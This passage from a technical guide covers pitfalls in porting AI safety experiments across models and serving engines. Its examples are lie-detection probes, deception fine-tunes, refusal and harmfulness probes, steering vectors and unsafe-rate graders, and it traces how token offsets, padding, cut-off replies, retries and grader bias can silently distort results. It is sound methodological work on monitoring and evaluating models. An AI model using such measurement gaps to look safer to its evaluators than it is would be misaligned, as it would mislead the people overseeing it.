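| The user's question | 30–35 | 24–29 |
| Tokens between question and reply | 36–40 | 30–34 |
| "Beautiful" | 41 (ID 47618) | 35 (ID 46518) |
| End-of-turn marker after the reply | 43 | 37 |
| Last token | The same end-of-turn marker | A newline (38) |

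Code that reads token position 35 gets the question mark in Llama but the word "Beautiful" in Qwen. In Qwen, a probe meant to predict a lie before the model tells it would read the start of the answer instead, which might even improve its accuracy.

Counting from the end looks safer. If the prompt stops where the reply would begin, the question mark is sixth from the end in both models. But reasoning models can add more tokens there. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), Qwen3's template inserts an empty reasoning block when thinking is off, and the template of QwQ, an earlier reasoning model, always adds an opening reasoning tag. If each tag is one token, index −6 reads the following:

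| End of the prompt | Index of the question mark | What index −6 reads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 or Qwen2.5 | −6 | The question mark |
| QwQ, opening reasoning tag | −8 | The newline after the user's turn |
| Qwen3, empty reasoning block | −10 | The word "assistant" |

The default can also differ between models in the same family. According to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* page for TRL, its training library, thinking is on by default for Qwen3.5 models of 4B and larger and off for those of 2B and smaller. A researcher who debugs a port on the 2B model and then switches to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B should explicitly turn thinking on or off.

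The added system messages differ too. Qwen2.5's message names Alibaba Cloud and describes the model as a helpful assistant, while Qwen3 has no default message. Llama's message contains a date. In this output it is 18 April 2025, the day the article appeared, so the template apparently inserts the current date, and activations cached on different days may come from slightly different prompts. For an experiment on honesty, it is better to give both models the same explicit system message and to rerun the old model with it.

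### Why a few tokens can change the finding

Nearby token positions can hold different information. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept mostly resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. The earlier position mainly encodes whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse.

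In the example conversation, these positions are only five tokens apart. If a port moved a harmfulness probe from one to the other, the probe would measure refusal instead, and on a jailbreak it could indicate that the model represents the request as harmless.

The tokens after the instruction also affect behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues removed them, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2. An evaluation that drops these tokens by mistake would therefore make the new model look less safe than it is.

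In Transformers, the argument `add_generation_prompt=True` adds the tokens that open the assistant's reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide says that Llama models have no such tokens, but the Llama 3.2 output above contains four of them. Ki-Seki reports in *Qwen3-1.7B does not reliably enter assistant role without explicit generation prompt* that when the prompt lacked these tokens, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 generated them itself, while Qwen3-1.7B often failed to start a reply. If the old script omitted the argument, the omission may have had no visible effect until the port.

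### Start tokens and language tokens

Many models are trained with a start token at position 0. Attention heads often put excess attention on the first positions, which is called an attention sink. *the curious case of the bos token* recounts an earlier finding that performance collapsed when these positions dropped out of the stored keys and values.

Activations at the first token positions are unusual enough to distort averages. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* tested a method for reading predictions from intermediate layers. Leaving out more of the first positions improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the method still did worse than the older one in every comparison. Code that skips the start token by its ID would skip nothing on Qwen, which has no start token, so the port should skip position 0 whatever token is there.

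TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* page explains that the library adds a start token to text prompts by default, even for models trained without one. Qwen tokenizers have no start token, so in the July 2026 sweep the library fell back to inserting the end-of-turn marker. The prompt then began as if a turn had already ended, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model generated nothing until the agent turned the setting off for that adapter.

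Comparing logits on identical tokens would not have caught this, because Hugging Face's model would have received the same wrong token. The sweep's log entry for the Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts adapter doesn't include the setting, so anyone who uses that adapter should print the first token.

The library's `generate()` function ignores the start-token setting and uses the tokenizer's own format. If a tokenizer doesn't add a start token, the same text can have one more token in a cached forward pass than in generation, which shifts every position by one.

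A script can also add the start token twice if it uses the template to turn the conversation into text and then tokenizes that text with default settings, because both steps add the token. *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior* shows this for Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, where the token IDs begin 5, 5 instead of 5. irvingjr reported the same error in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer* and wrote that TRL's fine-tuning trainer used the setting that causes it. Hugging Face recommends either tokenizing directly through the template or passing `add_special_tokens=False` in the second step.

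On Llama, a doubled start token moves the question mark from position 35 to 36, but the same code adds no extra token on Qwen2.5. If the original Llama experiment had this bug, a correct port could give different results for that reason alone, so the researcher would have to fix the old code before comparing the models.

A missing language token explained the low text-quality scores of two multilingual models in the sweep, M2M100 and IndicBART (which scored 32.5). The agent confirmed that M2M100 translated correctly once it had the token. Florence-2, a vision model, scored zero because it requires a task prompt and ended its output immediately when given ordinary text.

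### Padding

When several prompts run in one batch, the tokenizer pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest. If the Llama prompt, which has 41 tokens before the reply, shares a batch with a 50-token prompt, padding on the left moves its question mark from position 35 to 44. Padding on the right leaves the question mark at 35, but index −1 then points to a padding token.

TransformerLens always pads on the left for batched generation, whatever the tokenizer's default. Token positions found in a right-padded forward pass are therefore wrong during generation for every prompt except the longest. A simple test is to run one prompt alone and then in a batch of prompts with different lengths, and compare the activations at the chosen token. This test matters more for Qwen3.5, because its Gated DeltaNet layers could carry left padding forward in their running state if the code doesn't mask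 it.

### Scoring an answer by its token

Some evaluations compare the logits of two answers, such as "Yes" and "No", right after the prompt. If the token IDs are hardcoded, they need to be replaced when the code is ported to a model with a different tokenizer. Llama's ID for "Beautiful", 47618, is also valid in Qwen's vocabulary but belongs to another token, so the code would return the wrong token's logit without raising an error.

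Spaces and capitals also matter, since "hello", " hello" and "Hello" are different tokens. In both example templates, the reply starts directly after a newline, so its first word has no leading space. If the old code used a plain prompt ending in "Answer:", it probably scored the token with a leading space.

An answer may also be one token in the old model and several in the new one. Its log probability is then the sum over its tokens:

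log P(a) = Σ_i log P(a_i | prompt, a_1, …, a_{i−1})

Suppose the new tokenizer splits "dishonest" into "dis" and "honest". If "dis" has a probability of 0.5 and "honest" then has 0.6, the whole word has a probability of 0.3. Code that reads only the first token would report 0.5, which also covers other words that start with "dis", such as "disputed". Answers with more tokens also tend to get lower probabilities, because their probabilities are products of more terms. Labels such as A and B avoid both problems if each is a single token in both models. The code should check this.

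Splits like this can also ruin activation patching. If the honest and dishonest versions of a prompt differ by one token in length, every later position is off by one, and the patch replaces one word's activation with a different word's.

If thinking is on, the first generated token belongs to the reasoning, so its logits are weak evidence of the final answer. The agent can turn thinking off, or let the model finish reasoning and then score the answer. lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates* page describes a setting that starts the reply with text such as "The answer is: ", but that text could end up inside the reasoning if the template ends in an opening reasoning tag. According to Hugging Face, Transformers' own option for starting a reply closes the reasoning block first. An answer without reasoning may differ from the one the model would normally give, so the researcher should choose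 the mode and report it.

### Loss masks

Training code gives the label −100 to tokens that don't count towards the loss. In the example, the loss should cover only the reply and its end-of-turn marker, which are at positions 41 to 43 in Llama and 35 to 37 in Qwen. Scripts often find where the reply starts by applying the template to the prompt alone and counting the tokens. If a script leaves out the generation prompt, it counts 37 tokens for Llama instead of 41, and the model also trains on the four tokens that introduce the reply.

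Changing the dataset's format can also change the loss mask. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* page, TRL leaves the prompt out of the loss by default when each example has separate prompt and completion fields. When examples are stored as lists of messages, the researcher has to set `assistant_only_loss=True` to train only on the assistant's messages. If an agent converts the data from the first format to the second without this setting, the model also trains on the users' messages.

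The setting only works if the template marks where the assistant's output starts and ends, and most published templates don't. TRL substitutes corrected templates for some model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3.5. For other models, someone has to add the marks. The marked text should exclude the tokens that open the reply but include the end-of-turn token, because the model has to learn when to stop.

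Many scripts use the end-of-turn token for padding and then mask every padding token by its ID. This also masks the real end-of-turn tokens, so the fine-tuned model may never learn to stop. Generation has its own list of stop tokens. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping* page says to read this list from `model.generation_config.eos_token_id`, not from the tokenizer. The list has three tokens for Llama 3 chat models and two for Qwen3.

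Qwen3's template adds an empty reasoning block before the last reply in a training example if that reply has no reasoning. Old training data from Llama contains no reasoning, so a deception fine-tune could also teach Qwen3 to skip its reasoning before lying. The researcher should deliberately choose whether to mask the empty block or add reasoning to the data.

The same template removes reasoning from earlier turns once the conversation continues. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* page shows an assistant message losing its empty reasoning block when a tool result follows it. Activations saved turn by turn may therefore differ from those computed on the finished conversation. TRL's `is_chat_template_prefix_preserving` function tests a template for this behaviour.

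### How much templates have changed scores

The documented cases come mostly from ordinary benchmarks, not from alignment experiments. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, traced a 48-point gap between comparable models to a template mismatch. The scoring code had taken the first answer letter in an explanation as the model's choice. In another test, the instructions contained a literal placeholder that broke the output of four of the ten models, two of which returned mostly empty answers. Removing the placeholder restored valid answers from all four.

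A model's own chat template doesn't always give the best score. *CaLLM* (2026) found that Gemma 3 scored 0.21 on one set of tasks with its native chat format and 0.31 with the plain instruction format of the Alpaca dataset, but on another set the scores were almost equal. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that using a chat template lowered accuracy on maths questions for all six models it tested. The published code it was reproducing used a template for three Qwen models but not for LLaMA-3.2-3B, so part of any difference between the families could have come from the format.

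These results support recording the format and keeping it consistent, but they are a poor reason to drop the template from a safety experiment. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on the template's tokens, and a higher maths score would not make up for measuring refusal in a format that the model's users never see.

### Checking the tokens before a run

The following code prints every token, finds the end of the user's question by its content, and checks that two ways of tokenizing the conversation agree:

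```python
text = tok.apply_chat_template(messages, tokenize=False,
                               add_generation_prompt=True)
enc = tok(text, add_special_tokens=False, return_offsets_mapping=True)
ids = enc["input_ids"]
for i, t in enumerate(ids):
    print(i, t, repr(tok.decode([t])))

end = text.rindex(question) + len(question) - 1
pos = next(i for i, (a, b) in enumerate(enc["offset_mapping"])
           if a <= end < b)
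assert tok.decode([ids[pos]]).endswith(question[-1])

direct = tok.apply_chat_template(messages, tokenize=True,
                                 add_generation_prompt=True,
                                 return_dict=True)["input_ids"]
assert ids == direct
```

For the example conversation, `pos` should be 35 with Llama 3.2 and 29 with Qwen2.5. The code needs a fast tokenizer, which can map each token to the characters it covers. The code must also use the same template options as the experiment, including the thinking mode. If a batch is padded on the left, the script must add the number of padding tokens to `pos`.

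For activation patching, the agent should also assert that both prompts have the same number of tokens and print the positions where they differ. For fine-tuning, it should decode only the tokens whose label isn't −100 and check that they form the reply and its end-of-turn marker.

Saving the token IDs with the results makes later changes easy to spot. A port may require a newer version of Transformers, and version 5 redesigned the library's tokenizers (Hugging Face, *Tokenization in Transformers v5*, 2025). The agent should therefore also compare the old model's IDs before and after the upgrade.

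## Moving evaluation code to a different serving engine

Even with the right tokens, an evaluation can get different replies when a different program runs the model. A port often switches to a faster program because newer models are larger and write long reasoning before they answer. In *vLLM-Lens*, a post about its plugin for reading activations inside vLLM, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that Transformers is roughly ten times slower than vLLM. With the plugin, AISI ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on four machines.

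Some moves to a new engine fail visibly. Forgather's *vLLM Integration Guide* reported in March 2026 that the project's vLLM support was broken because Forgather had moved to Transformers 5 before vLLM supported it. vLLM (2026) checks its releases for silent errors, but those checks can't cover a researcher's own hooks and scoring code.

### What a serving engine does differently

Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, explain several of the techniques that make serving engines fast. Most of them interfere with experiment code in some way:

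| Technique | How it works | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Fused kernels | One GPU program does several steps without storing the values in between | Attention scores never reach main memory, so no hook can read them |
| Continuous batching | Each forward pass puts tokens from many requests in one long list | `output[:, -1]` no longer selects each prompt's last token |
| CUDA graphs | The engine replays recorded GPU operations | Python hooks may never run |
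| Prefix caching | Requests that begin with the same text share stored keys and values | Hooks don't run on the shared tokens |
| Quantized weights | The weights have 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 | Activations and replies shift slightly |
| Tensor parallelism | Several GPUs each compute part of every layer | A hook on one GPU sees only some of the heads |

Prefix caching is a particular danger for steering. If a script runs the unsteered baseline first and then the same prompts with a steering vector, the engine may reuse the baseline's keys and values, so that the vector acts on little more than the generated tokens. If the steered run comes first, the baseline may reuse its keys and values. Blum and colleagues say their own system doesn't support different interventions on requests with a shared prefix. Turning prefix caching off, or using a separate server for each condition, avoids the problem.

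### Why the same prompt can get different replies

Identical prompts often get different replies even at temperature 0, where the engine always picks the token with the highest logit. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

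Serving engines add numbers in an order that depends on the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found several ways this happens. The attention code splits a request's keys and values into a number of pieces that depends on the batch. A mixture-of-experts layer uses the settings tuned for the token count closest to the batch's, and the GPUs combine their results by a method that depends on how much data they exchange. Some FP8 formats also set one rounding scale for the whole batch, so one request can change how coarsely the engine rounds another's activations. When two tokens are nearly tied, any of these can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

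*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes variation caused by changes in the batch from run-to-run randomness, in which results vary even when the batch is the same. One source of run-to-run randomness is uncommon in current inference code. A script that sends a prompt twice to an idle server will therefore usually get the same reply, but this doesn't show that replies are stable under load. A 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post, quoted by Willison (2025), likewise attributes the variation to changing server load rather than to the GPUs themselves.

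According to Zhu (2025), Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar tests by SGLang's developers on Qwen3-8B, in which 50 trials gave up to 18 different replies in normal mode and one in the new deterministic mode.

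Xin and colleagues measured how much this matters for a benchmark score. They ran 1,319 grade-school maths problems through SGLang at three loads, from eight requests at a time to all of them at once:

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 | 484 |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7–94.0% | 94.6–94.9% |

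Averages over many prompts are therefore fairly safe, at least for questions with one right answer, but comparisons of individual replies are not. An experiment that counts how many replies a steering vector changes needs a control that reruns the unsteered model at a different load, because 60% of Qwen's texts changed without any steering.

Different engines also compute different log probabilities for the same tokens. Xin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on replies from SGLang and recomputed each token's log probability in Transformers. Between 1.0% and 47.7% matched bit for bit. With SGLang in deterministic mode and batch-invariant operations in Transformers, 9.9% to 63.9% matched, so an engine can give repeatable results that still differ from the reference implementation. Even tiny differences count as mismatches in this test, so these figures don't show how large the differences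 were.

Researchers often generate replies with vLLM and then compute the activations for those replies in Transformers. The activations then come from a slightly different computation than the one that generated the reply. This is probably harmless for a residual-stream probe on a dense model, but in a mixture-of-experts model the two engines may route tokens to different experts, as they do in reinforcement learning.

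### What repeatable replies cost

| Method | Who measured it | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | Thinking Machines, as LMSYS reports | 61.5% slower |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | LMSYS, on Qwen3-8B | 34% slower on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Xin and colleagues, on two larger models | 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Xin and colleagues, on the same models | 2.83 to 10.3 times as long per token |
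| Detent | Xin and colleagues, on the same models | 1.01 to 1.22 times as long per token |

Detent keeps the fast kernels but fixes the few values that let the batch affect which kernel runs. It needs tuning for each type of workload. The largest gaps between Detent and the built-in modes came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so a researcher who controls the request rate should expect a smaller gap. *CoRun* (2026) describes another approach, padding batches to fixed shapes, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

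For a test set of a few hundred prompts, even a tenfold slowdown is acceptable. An agent can use the deterministic mode while it debugs the port, then run the full evaluation several times in normal mode to see how much the result varies. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and *LLM-42* (2026) observes that deterministic inference is mostly limited to such uses.

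Even in deterministic mode, changing the number of GPUs can change the replies. In tests by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's seeded replies also changed whenever one other request in the batch used temperature 0 or top-p sampling, so one server shouldn't mix sampling settings. The models in these tests use ordinary attention, so the results don't show whether the deterministic modes work for the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

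### Reading and steering activations inside the engine

Several tools now let researchers access activations without leaving vLLM. AISI's plugin is on the Python package index as *vLLM-lens*, version 1.1.0. The *nnsight* package includes a vLLM wrapper, and its developers uploaded version 0.8.4 in November 2026. IBM maintains a public repository for *vLLM Hook*, and *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's latest version. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, an open-source library. vLLM can also save hidden states itself, as ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* explains. OrigaMI is a research prototype, and its paper compares it with EasySteer, a steering framework for vLLM.

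| Tool | What it reads | Can it steer? | Speed, as measured by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own feature | Hidden states of chosen layers, for prompt tokens only | No | No figure |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Yes | About 20% slower than plain vLLM |
| NNsight's vLLM wrapper | Inputs and outputs of modules | Yes | Version 0.6.3 was 10.6 times slower than vLLM-Lens |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Hidden states, queries and keys | Yes | "Small" overhead |
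| DMI-Lib | Most values except attention scores | No | 0.4% to 6.8% slower on offline batches |
| OrigaMI | Eight kinds of location, and large attention scores | Yes | 1.8% lower throughput on average |
| EasySteer | Nothing | Yes | Close to OrigaMI for simple steering, up to 39% lower throughput for complex steering |

These figures come from different models and machines, and mostly from each tool's own developers, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The exceptions are the NNsight figure, which AISI measured, and the EasySteer figure, which Blum and colleagues measured. AISI extracted one layer's activations from OPT-30B for 1,000 prompts and found vLLM-Lens 8.1 times faster than Transformers and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. AISI tuned vLLM-Lens, its own plugin, on the same cluster, which may have helped the plugin's speed. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight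 matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

Hooks work with CUDA graphs only if the tool records them as part of the graph. vLLM Hook does this by default, but its optional PyTorch hooks run only in eager mode, without CUDA graphs. OrigaMI also records its operations, which read a table that marks which requests to steer. The engine can update this table between forward passes, so one batch can contain both steered and unsteered requests.

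Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the residual stream once the GPUs have added up their partial results. vLLM-Lens therefore reads the stream from one GPU but steers on all of them. If an agent's own hook steered on only one, the copies would differ. If the hook added the steering vector to the partial results on four GPUs, the sum would include it four times. Attention heads are also numbered separately on each GPU, so when four GPUs split 32 heads evenly, head 17 (counting from zero) is head 1 on the third GPU.

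vLLM's fused code creates a further trap. It keeps the latest block's output and the rest of the residual stream in separate tensors, so the steering hook in *VERS* (2026) edits their sum. A probe that reads only the first tensor gets a vector of the right width with most of the stream missing. Adding a fixed steering vector to either tensor gives the right sum, but removing a direction or scaling the stream requires both. In mixture-of-experts layers, VERS makes the edit after the model has combined the experts' outputs.

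Capturing a model's internal values with hooks can change its replies. Yu and colleagues found that most of their hooks left Qwen3-0.6B's output identical, but at 16-bit precision, hooks on queries and keys changed it slightly because they split a fused kernel. An agent should compare replies in deterministic mode with capture on and off.

Defaults need checking as well. vLLM's documentation includes a launch script for saving hidden states that, by default, adds the model's last layer to the layers the researcher requested. Code that assumes the last saved tensor comes from the last requested layer would read the wrong one. The example configuration for capturing activations with vLLM-Lens limits the output to one token and turns thinking off. Both settings suit capturing activations, but an agent that reused the configuration for the evaluation would cut every reply to a single token.

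AISI found that coding agents struggle to reason about vLLM's internals but can add hooks to vLLM-Lens fairly easily, which fits the TensorBench results.

### Sampling settings and log probabilities

vLLM's server takes its default sampling settings from the `generation_config.json` file that comes with the weights. A new model can therefore change the temperature or top-p value without any change to the evaluation script. Engines also fill gaps differently. If neither the file nor the script sets top-k, Transformers samples from the 50 most probable tokens, while vLLM samples from all of them.

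Some hardware supports fewer sampling settings. AWS Neuron's *vLLM User Guide for NxD Inference* lists only temperature, top-k and top-p for Amazon's chips. If the old evaluation used a repetition penalty, the agent must check whether the new server applies it. The safest approach is to send every setting with each request and save the settings with the reply.

An evaluation that scores "Yes" against "No" by log probability depends on which values the engine returns. vLLM's `logprobs_mode` setting determines whether these are logits or log probabilities, and whether vLLM computes them before or after applying the temperature. Suppose "Yes" has a logit of 2, "No" has a logit of 0 and other tokens have negligible probability. The probability of "Yes" is 88% before applying a temperature of 0.5 and 98% after. If the script treats the logit of "Yes" as a log probability, it computes a probability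 of e², or about 7.4. This is above the maximum of 1, but a script that only checks which answer scores higher would not reveal the error.

Cobi Inc's *vLLM Backend* handles this well by raising an error for certain calculations unless the mode is `raw_logits`. The agent should also check what the script does when an answer is missing from the returned log probabilities, because servers return them for only the top few tokens. If the script fills in zero for a missing log probability, it gives that answer a probability of 100%.

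### Cut-off replies

A reasoning model can reach the output limit before it starts its answer. If the server returns the reasoning separately, the answer will be empty, and a script that checks it for harmful content will find none. The default limit in vLLM's `SamplingParams` is 16 tokens.

Suppose 25% of a model's full replies are unsafe, the server cuts off 8% of all replies before any unsafe content appears, and the script scores those as safe. If cut-offs are independent of content, 92% of the unsafe replies remain, so the reported rate is 0.25 × 0.92 = 23%. But unsafe replies may be longer, since following harmful instructions usually takes more words than refusing. In each row below, the server still cuts off 8% of all replies:

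| Unsafe replies cut off | Safe replies cut off | Reported rate, cut-offs scored as safe | Reported rate, cut-offs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 23% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 21.7% |
| 32% | 0% | 17% | 18.5% |

Leaving out the cut-off replies gives the right answer only in the first row. If the old model had the same true rate and no cut-offs, the new model would look a third safer in the last row.

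The researcher can't observe the first two columns, but she can calculate limits. If 20% of all replies are complete and unsafe and 8% are cut off, the true unsafe rate is between 20% and 28%. vLLM marks each cut-off reply with the finish reason `length`, so the agent can count them.

Raising the limit and rerunning everything fixes the problem. Redrawing only the cut-off replies still gives a biased rate, because it replaces long replies with average ones. In the second row, if every prompt has the same 25% risk, redrawing gives 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 22% instead of 25%, even when the new limit cuts nothing off.

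### Parsers, retries and graders

A model's name doesn't always make clear which parser it needs. In an NVIDIA example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 needs the `deepseek_r1` parser for its reasoning and the `hermes` parser for its tool calls. With the wrong tool parser, a call may stay in the reply's text while the list of tool calls is empty. An evaluation that counts attempts to use a forbidden tool would then report zero.

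Field names can also change. vLLM renamed the reasoning field from `reasoning_content` to `reasoning`, and a script that substitutes an empty string for a missing field could make it look as though the model never reasoned. The agent should count empty answers, empty reasoning fields and replies that still contain raw reasoning or tool tags, and read a few of each.

Retries can change which replies are counted without anyone noticing. OpenAI's Python client, which many scripts use to call vLLM, retries a failed request twice by default. If long replies time out, retrying favours shorter ones. Some evaluation scripts also resend the request whenever they can't parse a reply. Suppose 25% of replies are unsafe, and parsing fails for 20% of unsafe replies and 5% of safe ones. A script that retries until parsing succeeds would report an unsafe rate of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.7125), or 21.9%. Saving every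 attempt makes this selection visible.

The grader, the program or language model that scores the replies, may also depend on the old model's style. If it catches a share s of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, a true rate p becomes

reported rate = s p + f (1 − p)

A grader might count a reply as unsafe unless it contains a known refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". On the old model, with p = 25%, s = 98% and f = 2%, it reports an unsafe rate of 26%. If the new model often refuses in other words and f rises to 15%, the reported rate is 36%, although the true rate hasn't changed.

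This error raises the rate and cut-offs lower it, so a port with both can produce a plausible number by accident. Hand-labelling a random sample of replies from each model gives separate estimates of s and f. The sample should include replies that the grader scored as safe, because cut-off text and missed tool calls end up among them.

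## Testing that the ported code computes the same numbers

Two errors can cancel out in a final score, so a port also needs tests of the numbers inside the model. These tests run the ported code and the reference implementation on the same tokens and compare these numbers. A handful of prompts is usually enough, so the agent can repeat the tests after every edit.

### Recording the reference outputs

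The researcher should save reference outputs before the agent changes anything. Otherwise, if the agent edits shared code or upgrades a library, both sides of the comparison would change together. A port needs two sets of reference outputs. One comes from the original experiment on the old model and shows whether the agent has broken code that used to work. The other comes from running the new model in Transformers without any of the experiment's code.

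*Scientific validation*, from the DNA-modeling project GPN, describes a good format for these records. GPN keeps small test files with the model revision, number format, device and tolerance for each. An optional test also downloads fixed revisions of the published models and checks their outputs.

The file should contain the token IDs, the logits and every layer's hidden states for each prompt. A 50-token prompt on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B needs about 50 MB for the logits and 17 MB for the hidden states at 32-bit precision. The prompts have to exercise the features that the experiment depends on. If some layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, a port that lacks this limit can still match the original on a 50-token prompt, so at least one prompt should be longer than 512 tokens. One batch should also mix prompts of different lengths.

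### Finding the first disagreement

TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* explains how to compare two versions of a model. Both run at 32-bit precision with `eager` attention, the plain implementation in Transformers, because faster attention code can hide bugs. Dropout has to be off, and the weights should be unprocessed. According to TransformerLens' *Tests*, the library runs on the CPU by default on Apple computers to protect against silent errors on Apple's GPUs.

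The agent starts with a single token, then tries 5 to 10 tokens, then a longer prompt. Most adapter bugs show up with one token, according to TransformerLens. But a single-token test can't detect a rotary error, or any other mistake that changes only the attention weights. If the outputs match for one token but not for ten, the agent should look first at the queries, keys, position encoding and attention mask.

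When the logits disagree, the agent compares the hidden states from the embedding upwards:

```python
saved = torch.load("reference.pt")
for i, (a, b) in enumerate(zip(saved["hidden"], hidden)):
    largest = (a - b).abs().max().item()
    relative = ((a - b).norm() / a.norm()).item()
    print(i, largest, relative)
assert (saved["logits"] - logits).abs().max() < 1e-4
```

The direction of the last comparison matters because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN (an invalid number) is false. If the port returns NaN, the assertion fails, as it should. A script that raises an error only when the difference is greater than 0.0001 would not catch it.

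Small differences are normal and tend to grow with depth, so the agent should look for the first sudden jump. In Qwen3.5, an error in the full-attention code would first appear after the fourth layer. False alarms are common at the last layer because, in Llama and many other models, the last hidden state that Transformers returns has already passed through the final normalization and won't match the layer's raw output.

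Within the layer where the jump occurs, the agent compares one component at a time. TransformerLens lists the usual causes, starting with rotary errors as the most frequent. Others include:

| First difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Embedding output | Missing embedding scale |
| Normalization output, by a tiny amount | Wrong ε, the small constant that prevents division by zero |
| Attention output, although queries, keys and values match | Wrong number of key-value heads |
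| First feed-forward output, although the gate matches | Gated block connected as an ordinary one |
| Residual stream, by a constant factor | Missing offset in the normalization weights |
| Logits, mostly the largest ones | Missing soft cap |

A soft cap c replaces a logit x with c · tanh(x / c). With a cap of 30, a logit of 3 becomes 2.99 and a logit of 60 becomes 28.9. A port without the cap can therefore match the reference closely on a prompt where all the logits are small.

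### Empty hooks and edits with a known result

Matching logits show that the model is right but give little evidence about the hooks. The simplest hook test attaches an empty hook, which returns its input unchanged. The logits should then be identical to those without the hook, because an empty hook does no arithmetic. If they differ at all, attaching the hook has changed something else, such as which attention code the model runs.

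A second test makes an edit whose effect the agent can calculate. Suppose a steering hook should add a vector u to the output of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's twentieth layer at token position 29. The agent runs the model with and without the hook and checks the changes:

| Value | Expected change |
|---|---|
| Input to the twentieth layer | None |
| Input to the twenty-first layer, position 29 | u, apart from rounding |
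| Input to the twenty-first layer, other positions | None |
| Every layer, positions 0 to 28 | None, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones |
| Logits at position 29 | Some change |

This test catches a hook placed one layer away from the intended layer, which nnterp's automatic tests would miss. The agent should read the layer inputs with separate PyTorch hooks, because the port's own activation cache may have the same layer-numbering mistake as the steering hook.

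If u is added after the last layer, the agent can also predict the new logits by normalizing h + u and multiplying by the unembedding matrix. For an experiment on single heads, it can set head i's output z_i to zero. The attention block's output should then change by −W_i z_i, where W_i contains the columns of the attention output matrix that belong to that head. If the agent uses the head size from the configuration file to make the prediction, this test catches code that splits each of Qwen's heads in two.

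### How much difference to accept

TransformerLens gives these figures for the largest absolute difference in a single forward pass:

| Precision and attention code | Usual difference |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, plain attention | Below 0.00005, and suspicious from 0.0001 |
| 32-bit, PyTorch's fused attention (`sdpa`) | Below 0.0005 |
| 16-bit (bf16), plain attention | Below 0.01 |

These tolerances are empirical values from one codebase, where the two versions being compared often run the same Hugging Face code. The bf16 tolerance in particular doesn't suit every port. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.125 apart, so a tolerance of 0.01 on a logit of 18 requires an exact match. An independent rewrite of the model could fail this test without having a bug.

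Component tests need to account for the size of the values. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark module* has default absolute and relative tolerances of 0.0001. In PyTorch's usual comparison, a port's value a passes against a reference value b if

|a − b| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 × |b|

This allows a difference of about 0.05 when b is 500. When b is 0.00005, it allows a difference twice as large as b, so a component that returned only zeros would pass. Outputs this small are most likely in tiny untrained models. The script also prints the relative difference for each layer, which would expose the error.

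A loose tolerance can also hide bugs. The StarCoder2 error from the July sweep was just above TransformerLens' tolerance of 0.03. After the fix, the difference fell to about 0.0000005, according to the TransformerLens log. The tolerance was therefore about 60,000 times larger than the rounding error, and a bug that caused a slightly smaller error would have passed. It is safer to measure the difference on a component known to be correct and set the tolerance a little above that difference.

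*Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (Bakshi, 2025) shows how easily a real difference can look like rounding. Bakshi loaded the small model SmolLM2-135M directly in bf16, then loaded it again in its default format and converted it to bf16. All 273 weight tensors matched, but the logits differed by 0.076 on average. The largest difference in a layer's output grew from 0.06 after the first layer to 6.0 after the last. Bakshi suspected rounding error but left the cause open.

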